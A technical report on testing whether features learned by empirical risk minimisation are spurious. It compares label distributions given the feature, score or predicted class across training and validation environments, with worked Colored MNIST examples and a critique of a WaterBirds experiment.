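# Testing whether features learned by empirical risk minimisation can be trusted, using goodness-of-fit tests between a training and a validation environment

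## What the check is for and the ideas it uses

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way of training a classifier, chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. ERM works well when new data resemble the training data. But any feature that predicts the label in the training data will lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with what makes the label correct. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are on green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so a network can do well by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

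The usual safeguard is to hold back part of the data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part held back. This catches memorisation but cannot catch reliance on the background, because the held-back photographs show cows on grass about as often as the training photographs do. Arjovsky and colleagues partly blame shuffling. The handwriting samples behind MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, came from different writers working under different conditions, and its makers mixed them so that the training and test sets would hold similar blends of writers. The mixing removed the evidence of which patterns hold across writers.

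Recent work gives reasons to expect networks to pick up such shortcuts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that two-layer networks learn the real signal more slowly the easier the shortcut is. In its experiments, the network kept the shortcut even after learning the signal. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz repeats a broader hypothesis from his own book, that training quickly finds a simple pattern covering most examples and memorises the exceptions. If he is right, even a perfect score on the training data would not show that a network had avoided shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) suggests that scale has not removed the problem.

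*Feature Matching Intervention* (Li and Xie, 2025) proposed a check for this fault. The check requires labelled data from a second setting. It uses a goodness-of-fit test to compare the distribution of the true label, given the features the model has learned, between the training setting and the second one. If the test finds a difference, the user should distrust those features.

### Environments and features

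An environment e is a setting that yields data from one joint distribution of inputs and labels, written P^e(X, Y). Different environments have different distributions, and can come from different places, times or measuring conditions. A validation environment is a labelled environment used to test the model but not to train it. Li and Xie use the term only when the distribution of the label given the feature differs from the one in training. This report uses "informative" for that narrower case.

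Li and Xie treat a network as two parts. The featurizer φ turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), which is the learned feature, and the classifier f turns that representation into a label, so the prediction is f(φ(x)). In their digit experiments, the featurizer is a convolutional network that reduces each image to 128 numbers, and the classifier is a three-layer network with two outputs. The boundary between φ and f is partly a matter of convention, because you can add an invertible transformation at the end of φ and undo it at the start of f without changing any predictions.

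A causal feature is a direct cause of the label in the assumed causal model. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but does not cause it, so their relationship can change in another environment. Li and Xie's model has one causal feature, which is the label's only direct cause, and one spurious feature, which does not cause the label directly or indirectly.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test case is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the grey-scale MNIST digits so that everyone would know which feature was which. Li and Xie also use it, and the construction below follows their coding.

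1. Give each image a preliminary label: 1 for the digits 0 to 4, and 0 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label Y, which the model has to predict.
3. Copy Y into a colour code, and flip the copy with probability e.
4. Colour the digit green if the code is 1 and red if it is 0.

The number e is the colour-flip rate, and it indexes the environments. The usual values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. (Arjovsky and colleagues number the two classes the other way round, but the pictures come out the same.)

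Shape is the causal feature here and colour the spurious one. Shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees with it 1 − e of the time. Given the label, shape and colour are independent, because step 3 uses nothing but the final label and a fresh random draw. With the two classes about equally common, as they are in MNIST, the label probabilities are these:

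| Colour-flip rate e | Probability of label 1, given a digit from 0 to 4 | Probability of label 1, given a green image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 10% |

A model trained at e = 0.1 relies on colour because colour predicts the label better than shape does. For a picture of a green 7, the colour favours label 1 by nine to one, and the shape favours label 0 by three to one. The two pieces of evidence are independent given the label, so the combined odds are three to one for label 1. The best guess follows the colour even when the shape disagrees, so a classifier with the lowest possible error rate at e = 0.1 makes no use of shape. The same is true for any e below 0.25, and for any e above 0.75 with the colours reversed.

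Such a classifier is right 90% of the time at e = 0.1 and 10% of the time at e = 0.9. In practice, Li and Xie's ERM model, trained at e = 0.1, scored 10.1% at e = 0.9. Choosing a model by ordinary validation accuracy would favour colour over shape, because on held-out images from e = 0.1 a colour model scores about 90% and the best possible shape model scores 75%.

In this construction the label causes the colour, so the correlation between them is real. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) avoid the word "spurious" for that reason in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. This report follows most of the literature in applying the word to any feature that predicts the label without causing it.

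### Invariance and where it comes from

The middle column of the table is constant, which illustrates invariance, meaning that the label distribution given a feature is the same in every environment considered. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) introduced the idea of testing for invariance to find causes. Its premise is that the distribution of a target, given all its direct causes, stays the same under any intervention on the other variables, as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself. The paper's method, invariant causal prediction, tests whether the target's distribution given each subset of the measured variables is stable across environments. It keeps only the variables that belong to every subset the test did not reject. If the test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the method has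 at least a 95% chance of naming no false causes. In one of the paper's gene-knockout examples, the activity of one gene varied clearly more under interventions than without them, but the difference was no longer significant after conditioning on the activity of a second gene. With only one environment, the empty subset also passes, so the method names no causes.

Invariant causal prediction chooses from a list of meaningful variables, but an image consists only of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore made invariance part of training. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a featurizer for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the average loss that grows when rescaling the model's output would lower the loss in one of the environments. For the usual cross-entropy loss and an unrestricted classifier,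 Lopez-Paz writes the condition as Y ⊥ E | φ(X), which means that, given the feature φ(X), the environment E carries no further information about the label Y. Li and Xie's check tests a learned feature for this property. On Colored MNIST, with e = 0.1 and e = 0.2 as training environments, ERM's accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% at e = 0.9, while IRM's was 70.8% in training and 66.9% at e = 0.9.

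IRM has not lived up to that start as a training method. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, in a linear model, it recovers the right predictor only when there are more training environments than dimensions of environment-dependent features, so images would require a great many environments. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the practical version can miss the invariance on very simple problems and generalise worse than ERM. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) summarises the benchmark results as "ERM is hard to beat". On PACS, an image benchmark with four visual styles, the averages reprinted in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) are 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, conceded in December 2026 that the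 evidence for it over ERM "was limited". He blames the hard optimisation problem and the few bits of information in a class label, and he now wants to look for invariance in the longer answers of language models.

The older, statistical branch is still active. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, use invariant sets of variables to predict the behaviour of people who react to the prediction, such as drivers who want a cheaper insurance quote. They also make clear that an invariant set can include effects of the target, provided that nobody intervenes on those effects. So although a complete set of direct causes must be invariant, other sets may be too. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) compares methods by what they require to stay fixed, such as regression coefficients, average losses,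 residuals or the full distribution of the target. Much of this variety disappears for a binary label, because the conditional mean determines the whole conditional distribution.

IRM's poor record counts less against the check than it might seem to, because most of the failures arise in the search for an invariant representation among countless candidates. The check only tests whether one feature, already trained and fixed, is stable. However, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the practical IRM penalty can accept a spurious feature when the training environments are very similar, and a test that compares two similar environments has the same weakness.

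### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim specific enough to imply what the data should look like. For this check, the null hypothesis is roughly that, given the learned feature, the label has the same distribution in both environments. A goodness-of-fit test measures how far the observed counts are from those expected under the null hypothesis.

Suppose a model trained at e = 0.1 classifies by colour, so that 90% of the images it assigns to class 1 have true label 1. Someone draws 200 images with predicted class 1 from a second environment and looks up their true labels. Treating the 90% as known, the null hypothesis implies that about 180 of them have label 1, give or take about four by chance. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a departure at least as large as the one observed. If the count is 176, the p-value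 is about 0.35 by a large-sample approximation, so a gap of this size is unremarkable. A count of 170 would have a p-value of about 0.02. If the second environment were e = 0.9, the count would be near 20 and the p-value would be practically zero.

The significance level is a threshold, commonly 0.05, that the user fixes beforehand. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. At a level of 0.05, the test has at most about a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Rejecting a causal feature is a false alarm, and the significance level limits false alarms only if the causal feature really is invariant across the two environments. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.35 does not mean that the feature has a 35% chance of being sound.

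Power is the probability that the test rejects when the two distributions differ by a stated amount. With 200 images and a level of 0.05, the test in the example would reject about 98% of the time if the true share of label 1 in the second environment were 80%, but only about 60% of the time if it were 85%. A false pass occurs when the feature is spurious but the test does not reject. This can happen because there are too few images, or because the spurious link is as strong in the second environment as it was in training, in which case more images will not help.

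Peters and colleagues designed their method so that low power does little harm. With low power, more subsets of variables pass the test, so fewer variables belong to all of those subsets and the method identifies fewer causes. Low power is more dangerous in Li and Xie's use of testing, because the model stays in use when the test fails to reject.

Statisticians would call the comparison a conditional two-sample test. It checks whether the label has the same distribution given the feature in two populations, while allowing the feature's own distribution to differ. A change between environments in the proportion of green images with label 1 would therefore be evidence against a colour model, but even a large increase in the number of green images would not.

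### The workflow

Li and Xie train a model with ERM in one environment, then use labelled examples from a second environment to test whether the label distribution given the learned feature is the same as in training. If the test does not reject, they keep the ERM model. If it rejects, they use their alternative, Feature Matching Intervention (FMI), which retrains on a subsample where the label is independent of the first model's prediction.

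## Which distributions are compared: feature, score or predicted class

Written out in full, the null hypothesis that Li and Xie set out to test is:

P_train(Y | φ(X) = h) = P_val(Y | φ(X) = h), for every value h of the feature.

In their Colored MNIST network, h is a list of 128 numbers, and two images almost never share all 128. There is therefore no group of images with the same h in which to count labels. Li and Xie sort the images by predicted class instead, and test one hypothesis for each of the K classes:

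P_train(Y | prediction = k) = P_val(Y | prediction = k), for k = 1, …, K.

Every predicted class contains many images, so a standard chi-square test on the label counts is adequate. Li and Xie argue that the K hypotheses approximate the original one because the classifier maps different regions of the feature's range to different classes. The approximation is good in some cases and poor in others, including one of their own experiments.

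### With two classes, the test compares precision

The precision of a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. With two classes, the precision of class 1, P(Y = 1 | prediction = 1), determines the whole label distribution among images predicted as class 1, because the rest must have label 0. The same is true for class 0. So in a binary problem, Li and Xie's hypotheses are equivalent to each class having the same precision in both environments. For a model that classifies purely by colour, precision falls from 90% at e = 0.1 to 10% at e = 0.9, which explains why the p-values in their main experiment are close to zero.

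With more than two classes, the two environments must match in the mix of errors as well as in precision. For example, among the images that a model labels "cow", the shares of actual camels and horses must each be the same in both environments.

Comparing accuracies is no substitute for testing whether the class precisions are equal, because accuracy is the average of those precisions weighted by how often the model predicts each class. Suppose that precision is 90% for class 1 and 60% for class 0 in both environments. If the model predicts class 1 for half of the images in the first environment, its accuracy there is 75%. If the second environment has more of the images that the model puts in class 1, so that it predicts class 1 for 80% of them, its accuracy is 84%. Accuracy has changed, but both hypotheses are still true. Now suppose that the two precisions swap in the second environment,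 while the model predicts each class for half of the images in both. Accuracy is then 75% in both environments, although both hypotheses are false.

### Three levels of conditioning

The classifier computes a probability, called the score, from an image's feature vector, then applies a threshold to the score to predict a class. Each step gives the same value to some images that had different values before it. A user can compare label distributions at the level of the feature vector, the score or the predicted class.

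Conditioning on the full feature vector matches the hypothesis as Li and Xie state it. A test at this level can in principle detect a change in the label distribution anywhere in the feature space, but it needs methods for continuous, high-dimensional data and works only where the two environments overlap. Patel (2026) stresses in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that where one environment has no data, its label distribution could be anything, so there is nothing to compare. A feature-level test can also reject for a reason that does not affect the predictions. If the featurizer passes on both shape and colour but the classifier gives colour no weight, the label distribution given φ(X) still changes between environments, and the user would distrust a model whose outputs are sound.

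Conditioning on the score ignores whatever the classifier does not use. For example, a score-level test compares how often the label occurs among images with scores near 0.8 in training and in validation. It detects a spurious feature that shifts the model's confidence, even if the feature never changes a decision. It can miss changes that cancel out. Two kinds of image may get the same score for different reasons, and if the label becomes more likely for one kind and less likely for the other, its overall frequency at that score may not change.

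Comparing predicted classes allows the same kind of cancellation across a much wider group, because images with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 fall in the same class. The advantage is that the data are simple, because there are K groups, both environments usually have examples in each, and there is no need to choose bins or fit a model.

Comparing the feature, the score or the predicted class is equivalent if the feature takes only two values and the classifier assigns each value to a different class, as with a network that extracts only colour. The predicted class then determines the feature, and Li and Xie's approximation is exact.

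### The score level and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the cases with a score of 0.9 have label 1. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) connect calibration with invariance in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. In their example, a classifier gives certain patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the features behind the score relate differently to illness in the two hospitals, and one may suspect a spurious correlation.

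Their formal result concerns a binary classifier that is invariant at the score level, meaning that any given score corresponds to the same frequency of label 1 in every training environment. Such a classifier need not be calibrated. For example, a score of 0.9 could correspond to a frequency of 85% in every environment. A single remapping of the scores, which here changes 0.9 to 0.85, calibrates the classifier in all the environments without raising its mean squared error in any of them. Conversely, a classifier that is calibrated in every environment is invariant. A score-level version of Li and Xie's check therefore tests whether one calibration curve, the plot of observed frequency against score, fits both environments.

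In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues plotted this kind of curve on Colored MNIST for an ERM model, an IRM model, and an ERM model trained only on grey images and therefore invariant by construction. The IRM model was closer to invariance than the ordinary ERM model but departed from it at extreme outputs, which a test on predicted classes averages with the others.

Calibration in two environments is weak evidence that a model ignores spurious features. A useless model that gives every image the score 0.5 is perfectly calibrated wherever half of the labels are 1. However, Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier on Gaussian features must give zero weight to all d spurious features if it is calibrated in more than 2d environments, apart from degenerate choices of environment. Even with one spurious feature, this result requires at least three environments, and Li and Xie's check has two.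 *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) proves that predictors satisfying a suitable, stronger form of calibration are invariant across a whole set of environments.

### The same conditions in research on fairness

Fairness researchers study the same comparisons between demographic groups instead of environments. IRM is based on the condition that the average label given the representation is the same in every environment. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) matches this condition to the fairness criterion of group sufficiency, which usually conditions on a score rather than a vector.

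They also measure how badly a model violates sufficiency, using the sufficiency gap. This is the absolute difference between two environments in the frequency of label 1 among images with the same score, averaged over images. For a classifier that uses only colour, the gap is only 0.1 between the standard training environments, e = 0.1 and e = 0.2, but 0.8 between e = 0.1 and e = 0.9. The maximum is 1, and Creager and colleagues show that a colour classifier reaches it if one environment holds all the images whose colour agrees with the label and the other holds the rest. Their method searches the training data for such a split, then trains a new model to be invariant across it.

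For predicted classes, the matching fairness criterion is predictive parity, a term that *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) traces to a 2017 paper by Chouldechova. The strict version, adopted by Benger and Ligett in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), requires the frequency of label 1 to be equal across groups both among positive decisions and among negative ones. With environments in place of groups, these two requirements are Li and Xie's two hypotheses for a binary label. Some authors require equality only among positive decisions, which corresponds to testing predicted class 1 alone.

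Fairness researchers have long known that evaluating a model's scores and evaluating its decisions can lead to different conclusions. Benger and Ligett point out that even a perfectly calibrated score, one equal to the true probability in every group, generally violates predictive parity once a single threshold turns it into decisions. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives a small example with a threshold of 0.49. The violation occurs because groups differ in how their scores are distributed on each side of the threshold, and precision averages over that distribution. In Li and Xie's setting, a test on predicted classes can therefore reject a model whose scores are sound if the mix of images within a predicted class changes.

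Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) showed in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that ordinary training tends to produce group calibration without any special constraint. They bounded the departure from group calibration by how far the learned score falls short of the best possible one. This does not make a score-level test unnecessary, because their groups belong to the population from which the model learns, whereas a validation environment plays no part in training. Creager and colleagues add that the theory assumes convex losses, so it does not hold for neural network representations.

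### Why coarsening changes the hypothesis

Proposition 15 in Patel's paper shows that the class-level test differs from the feature-level test in more than sensitivity, and that the two need not lead to the same conclusion. The proposition concerns a representation Φ and a function w applied to it, and it has three parts.

1. If w is invertible, Φ is invariant exactly when w(Φ) is. Invariance depends only on which inputs the representation tells apart, and an invertible function keeps them all apart. Moving an invertible layer across the boundary between featurizer and classifier therefore leaves the hypothesis unchanged.
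2. If w merges some values of Φ, the invariance of Φ does not imply the invariance of w(Φ), and the invariance of w(Φ) does not imply the invariance of Φ.
3. If the representation is constant, it is invariant exactly when the overall label frequencies are the same in every environment.

Merging values of a representation can create an invariance or destroy one. In Colored MNIST, colour is not invariant. If red and green are merged into one value, the representation becomes constant, and it is invariant because about half of the images have label 1 in every environment. Shape is invariant, and it remains so in a new environment where 80% of the digits are from 0 to 4 instead of about half, because the label still agrees with shape 75% of the time. But if all shapes are merged into one value, only the overall frequency of label 1 is left, and this has risen from 50% to 65%, so the merged representation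 is not invariant.

A predicted class maps different images to the same value, though far fewer of them than a constant does. A pass or rejection at the class level therefore does not automatically apply to the feature.

Patel's simulations suggest that this matters outside contrived examples. He compared several test designs on a set of variables that was invariant by construction, so every rejection was a false alarm. One design grouped the data by the fitted value of a regression, which is a single number, like a score. At a nominal level of 5%, it rejected 49.3% of the time when the underlying relationships were linear. The grouping was not the only cause, because a design with a richer regression and no grouping rejected 6.0% of the time. In a harder setting, where the effect of the causes levelled off, the richer regression alone rejected 16.0% of the time, and adding grouping on the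 variables themselves reduced this to 8.7%.

### A published pass: trained at e = 0.6, tested at e = 0.4

In one Colored MNIST experiment, Li and Xie use e = 0.6 as the training environment and e = 0.4 as the validation environment. The test does not reject the ERM feature. They describe the two environments as relatively similar and conclude that the feature is "good enough based on the data at hand". Their plots cover predicted class 1.

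The two environments have similar values of e, but colour predicts opposite labels in them. In training, e = 0.6, so the colour code differs from the label 60% of the time and red favours label 1 at odds of 1.5 to 1. At e = 0.4, green favours label 1 at the same odds. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in both environments. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to these two bits, shape and colour, and the best possible classifier multiplies their odds. In training, a red digit from 0 to 4 therefore has odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1 in favour of label 1, a probability of 81.8%. A green one has odds of 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 to 1, or 66.7%.

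| Image | Probability of label 1 at e = 0.6, which is also the model's score | Probability of label 1 at e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 to 4, red | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| Digit 0 to 4, green | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| Digit 5 to 9, red | 33.3% | 18.2% |
| Digit 5 to 9, green | 18.2% | 33.3% |

Colour never outweighs shape, so the predicted class follows shape, with class 1 for the digits 0 to 4 and class 0 for the rest. Its precision is 75% in both environments because the effects of colour cancel out. In training, 55% of the images with predicted class 1 are red, and the precision is 0.55 × 81.8% + 0.45 × 66.7% = 75%. In validation, 45% are red, and the precision is 0.45 × 66.7% + 0.55 × 81.8% = 75%. The same holds for predicted class 0.

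For this ideal classifier, both class-level hypotheses are exactly true, so a larger sample would not help. A real network only approximates this classifier and might use colour to classify a badly written digit, but such digits are a small part of MNIST.

The relation between score and label, however, does change in validation. Only 66.7% of the validation images with a score of 81.8% have label 1, while 81.8% of those with a score of 66.7% do. The model is therefore more confident about the images on which it is now more often wrong. The sufficiency gap is 0.15, larger than the gap of 0.1 for a pure colour classifier between e = 0.1 and e = 0.2. A score-level test would detect this easily. Among 200 validation images with a score of 81.8%, about 164 would have label 1 if the training frequency still held, but the expected number is about 133, more than five standard deviations lower. In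 Li and Xie's terms, e = 0.4 is a validation environment for this model's score but not for its predicted class, so whether an environment is informative depends on the level of the test.

Their conclusion was right for hard decisions but wrong for probabilities. The ideal model's decisions depend only on shape, so they would keep their 75% precision even at e = 0.9. Its probabilities would be badly wrong there, because a green digit from 0 to 4 would still get a score of 66.7%, but only 25% of such images would have label 1.

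The predicted classes can also become unreliable if someone later moves the threshold. Suppose a user who wants fewer false positives accepts class 1 only when the score is above 75%. In this model, that selects the red digits from 0 to 4 and drops the green ones. Colour now affects the decision, and precision falls from 81.8% in training to 66.7% in validation. A class-level test at the new threshold could detect this fall, even though the model passed at the old one.

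The reverse holds in the usual training environment, e = 0.1, where the best classifier's decisions follow colour but its score also uses shape. A green digit from 0 to 4 scores 96.4%, and a green digit from 5 to 9 scores 75%. In both environments the score uses two features and the decision uses only one, so a test of the decision cannot establish what the network has learned.

### Choosing the level

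The test should compare distributions of the output that people will use. If a system acts only on the predicted class, at a fixed threshold, the class-level test is the relevant one, and its simplicity is an advantage. The user should run it at that threshold and repeat it if the threshold changes.

The test should condition on the score if anyone will use the probabilities, whether to rank cases by risk, set the threshold according to how serious each kind of error is, pass low-confidence cases to a person, or feed the score into another model. If the plan is to keep the featurizer and train a new classifier on top of it, only a test on φ(X) itself is adequate. The score is too coarse for that use because the new classifier may use information that the old one ignored.

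When the eventual use is uncertain, the score is the safer choice. Both tests can use the same labelled images, since a user can split each predicted class into a few score bands, compare the bands, and then compare the class totals. However, each band holds fewer images than the whole class, so a difference of a given size is harder to detect within it.

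## Choosing a validation environment that can expose a spurious feature

An environment is informative for a feature if the label distribution given that feature differs from the one in training (Definition 2 in Li and Xie's paper). By their Proposition 1, if ERM has learned a spurious feature, an informative environment for that feature exists, provided that the possible environments include every intervention on the causal and spurious features. The proof is to choose the intervention that makes the spurious feature independent of the label. In Colored MNIST, this means colouring each digit by a coin toss, which gives e = 0.5 and leaves only 50% of green images with label 1.

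The proposition covers all conceivable interventions, so it gives no reason to believe that the one hospital, season or camera a user has data from is informative. The definition also sets no minimum size for the difference. If a classifier uses only colour and was trained at e = 0.1, an environment with e = 0.11 qualifies, even though precision falls only from 90% to 89%.

If the spurious link is equally strong in both environments, the null hypothesis is true for the spurious feature. The test then rejects no more often than the significance level allows, about 5% of the time, however many images the user labels. For example, the test cannot expose a colour classifier if the second environment contains digits by new writers with thicker pens but the colours still follow e = 0.1. This is the method's main limitation, and a better test statistic would not remove it.

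In a milder case, Li and Xie trained at e = 0.8 and validated at e = 0.7, and the test did not reject the ERM feature. The best classifier at e = 0.8 predicts from colour, with red now indicating label 1. Its precision would be 80% in training and 70% in validation, so the environment is informative for it. But a comparison of two samples of 200 images would miss a gap that size more than a third of the time. Li and Xie's network may also have used shape for some images, which would have narrowed the gap.

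### What has to change between the environments

Researchers often ask for environments that are "sufficiently diverse". Patel splits this requirement into two conditions that can fail separately. He assumes that no environment changes how the label arises from its causes. If both conditions also hold, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it contains every direct cause of the label and none of the label's direct or indirect effects. His theorem is about named variables, but the reasoning also helps in choosing an environment for a learned feature.

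The descendant activation condition rules out sets of features that contain effects of the label by requiring the label's distribution given any such set to differ between at least two environments. For this to happen, something usually has to change how the label produces the effect. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from patient records and relies on whether a doctor prescribed antibiotics, a consequence of the illness. If a second hospital has similar patients and the same prescribing rules, the share of patients on antibiotics who have pneumonia will be the same there, and the feature will pass the test. Validating the model at a hospital that gives antibiotics to everyone with a fever would expose the feature.

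Parent activation rules out feature sets that omit a cause. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from age alone, although smoking also causes them. If people of the same age are equally likely to smoke in two towns, the risk at a given age is the same in both, and the model passes the test. It would fail in a third town where more young people smoke. The condition also covers features that merely accompany a cause, such as the grass behind a cow. To expose a model that relies on grass, the mix of animals that appear on grass has to differ between the training and validation photographs.

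Shifting a cause does not always expose a flawed model, because the cause's effect on the label can vanish. Patel's example is a relationship that levels off. Suppose a model predicts crop yields from rainfall and ignores fertiliser. Comparing two districts that use different amounts of fertiliser should reveal the omission, but if floods have ruined the harvest in both, the fertiliser makes no difference and the model passes the test. Patel concedes that we cannot tell from data whether this kind of cancellation has occurred.

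He also simulated the failure of parent activation, using five environments and 1,000 candidate variables, four of which were causes. One procedure reported the variables common to every set that passed the invariance test. Its score for overlap with the true causes, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.41 when every intervention environment disturbed every cause. The score fell to 0.15 when each cause was disturbed in only one environment, and to 0.03 when no cause was disturbed. This failure was safe because the procedure reported almost no variables rather than wrong ones.

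An effect of the outcome can still help predict it if no environment disturbs that effect. Kühne and colleagues define the "stable blanket", an invariant set that can include such effects. They prove that predicting from the stable blanket is at least as good as predicting from the direct causes alone, for two common kinds of goal that people reacting to a prediction might have. By the same logic, the antibiotics model is harmless wherever prescribing habits stay as they were in training.

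The validation environment should contain the disturbances that will occur when the model is used, and these can be hard to find in past data. In Kühne and colleagues' insurance example, the insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features, which affect the risk of a claim, and its colour, which does not. Before the insurer publishes its quotes, customers have no reason to choose a colour to lower their premium. The link between colour and claims could therefore be the same in two regions' past records, but change once customers learn how the insurer sets its prices.

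### The feature's values must overlap

The feature must relate to the label differently in the two environments but take the same values in both. Colored MNIST is ideal in this respect, because about half of the images are green in every environment and only the relationship between green and the label changes. If every digit in the second environment were green, a user could compare the green images but would learn nothing about the red ones. Li and Xie avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the range of feature values is the same in every environment.

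Patel found that strong interventions make a change in the label distribution easier to see, but also make the environments so different that one can almost tell from the feature values which environment a case came from. In his simulations, one standard test of conditional independence then rejected the true causes in at least 97% of runs, against a nominal 5%. He concludes that "no statistic can supply overlap that the design lacks". He ran into the same problem when he tried to build a benchmark from real data.

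A user can check for overlap before paying for labels, by running the model on the second sample and counting the images in each predicted class and score range. If one predicted class is nearly empty, the class-level test will have too few images to show much about that class, and the user should look for a different environment or collect more images of that kind.

### How to look for an informative environment

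The search for a validation environment should start from a feature suspected of being spurious. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) notes that some chest X-ray classifiers built during the COVID-19 pandemic relied on the patient's age or position. Position can predict illness in the training data if staff X-ray the sickest patients lying down. To test for this shortcut, a user needs validation data from a hospital, period or type of scanner for which position depends less on how ill the patient is. Next month's X-rays from the same hospital are easy to get, but position probably depends on illness just as strongly in them.

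If the records include the suspected spurious feature, the user can check the validation environment before testing the model. In the X-ray example, the user would compare the share of patients lying down who are ill in each hospital. If the shares are equal, the second hospital cannot expose a model that relies on position alone. The user can also train a model on the suspected feature alone and run the planned test on it. If the test does not reject this model, a pass for the real model does not show that it avoids the feature.

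Both environments should use the same labelling procedure. If two sites define the label differently, Patel's assumption about how the label arises fails, and a causal feature can then fail the test. A new site often has new annotators as well as new patients. Having one team label both samples using the same written definition removes the difference in labelling. Where this is too expensive, the team can relabel part of the training sample to see how often the two procedures disagree.

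A model may use several shortcuts, and an environment that disturbs one can leave another intact. Suppose each digit had both a colour and a border, each linked to the label. If an environment reversed the colours but kept the borders, it would expose a classifier that relied on colour, but one that relied on borders would still pass. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for training. It considers two spurious features that are independent given the label, one more predictive than the other, and splits the data into two groups in the way that best exposes the stronger one. The weaker feature keeps the same link to the label in both groups, so the best invariant classifier still uses it. The paper's criterion for a good set of groups is that any spurious information with a stable link across the groups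 must be useless for predicting the label.

Several environments that each vary a different suspected spurious feature are therefore better than one large environment that varies only one. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, so the user should choose the environments before looking at any results.

An informative environment can also be useful as training data. When Li and Xie trained on a mixture of e = 0.2 and e = 0.9, ERM learned a feature that passed their test. In an equal mixture, the colour code differs from the label 55% of the time, so colour predicts the label much less well than shape does. But a user who trains on both environments needs a third for an independent check.

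### WaterBirds: environments with only one label

Li and Xie also applied their test to WaterBirds, a dataset of images in which birds cut from photographs appear on land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the suspected shortcut is the background. They divided the images into four environments, one for each combination of bird and background. All the images in each environment therefore have the same label, so the distribution of the label is degenerate whatever feature a model uses.

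Comparing two single environments is useless because each contains only one type of bird. If both contain waterbirds, one on water and one on land, the label distributions are identical for every feature, so the test can never reject. If one contains waterbirds and the other landbirds, every "waterbird" prediction is correct in the first environment and wrong in the second. The test then rejects any model that classifies enough images in both environments as waterbirds, even if its mistakes have nothing to do with the background. A perfect model would classify no landbird as a waterbird, so there would be nothing to compare.

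Li and Xie may have combined some of the four groups, but their descriptions of the environments are inconsistent. They describe the test environment as landbirds on water in the main text, but as images with land backgrounds in the caption of the results table. In another caption, they describe the training images as having water backgrounds.

Suppose the main text is right and the other three groups were used for training. The training data then contain both landbirds and waterbirds, but every test image shows a landbird. Every waterbird prediction on the test images is therefore wrong, so even a model that ignored the background would fail the test if it made enough ordinary mistakes. Landbird predictions are always correct, even if the model relies on the background, so the test could reject for that class only because precision had improved.

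If the captions are right, both environments can contain both birds, but every training image has a water background. The difference between land and water then cannot help predict the bird, so ERM cannot learn the shortcut that the test is supposed to find. The proportions of the two birds also differ between the environments because, as Creager and colleagues note, the dataset mostly shows birds in their typical habitat. That change in proportions can alter precision even if the model makes the same kinds of mistake on both backgrounds.

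Li and Xie plot the p-values for the ERM and FMI features over 5,000 training steps, for both predicted classes and in both the training and validation environments. They draw no conclusion from these plots. The error bars come from five runs, and the axes extend down to −0.2 and in one plot up to 1.2, although a p-value must lie between 0 and 1. This suggests that the results varied widely between runs. Even a clear pattern would not show that the ERM model relied on the background or that the FMI model did not, because a low p-value could come from the single label or the changed mix of birds.

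A better design would put both birds on both backgrounds in every environment, keep the two birds equally common, and vary only how often each bird appears in its usual habitat. For example, 95% of each type of bird could be in its usual habitat in training and 50% in validation. The background would then predict the label well enough in training for a model to rely on it, and the link between background and label would be the main difference between the two environments.

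### What to do without a second environment

Some methods create environments by splitting the training data. EIIL, a method by Creager and colleagues, starts from an ERM model and gives each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. It then adjusts these probabilities to maximise the IRM penalty for that model.

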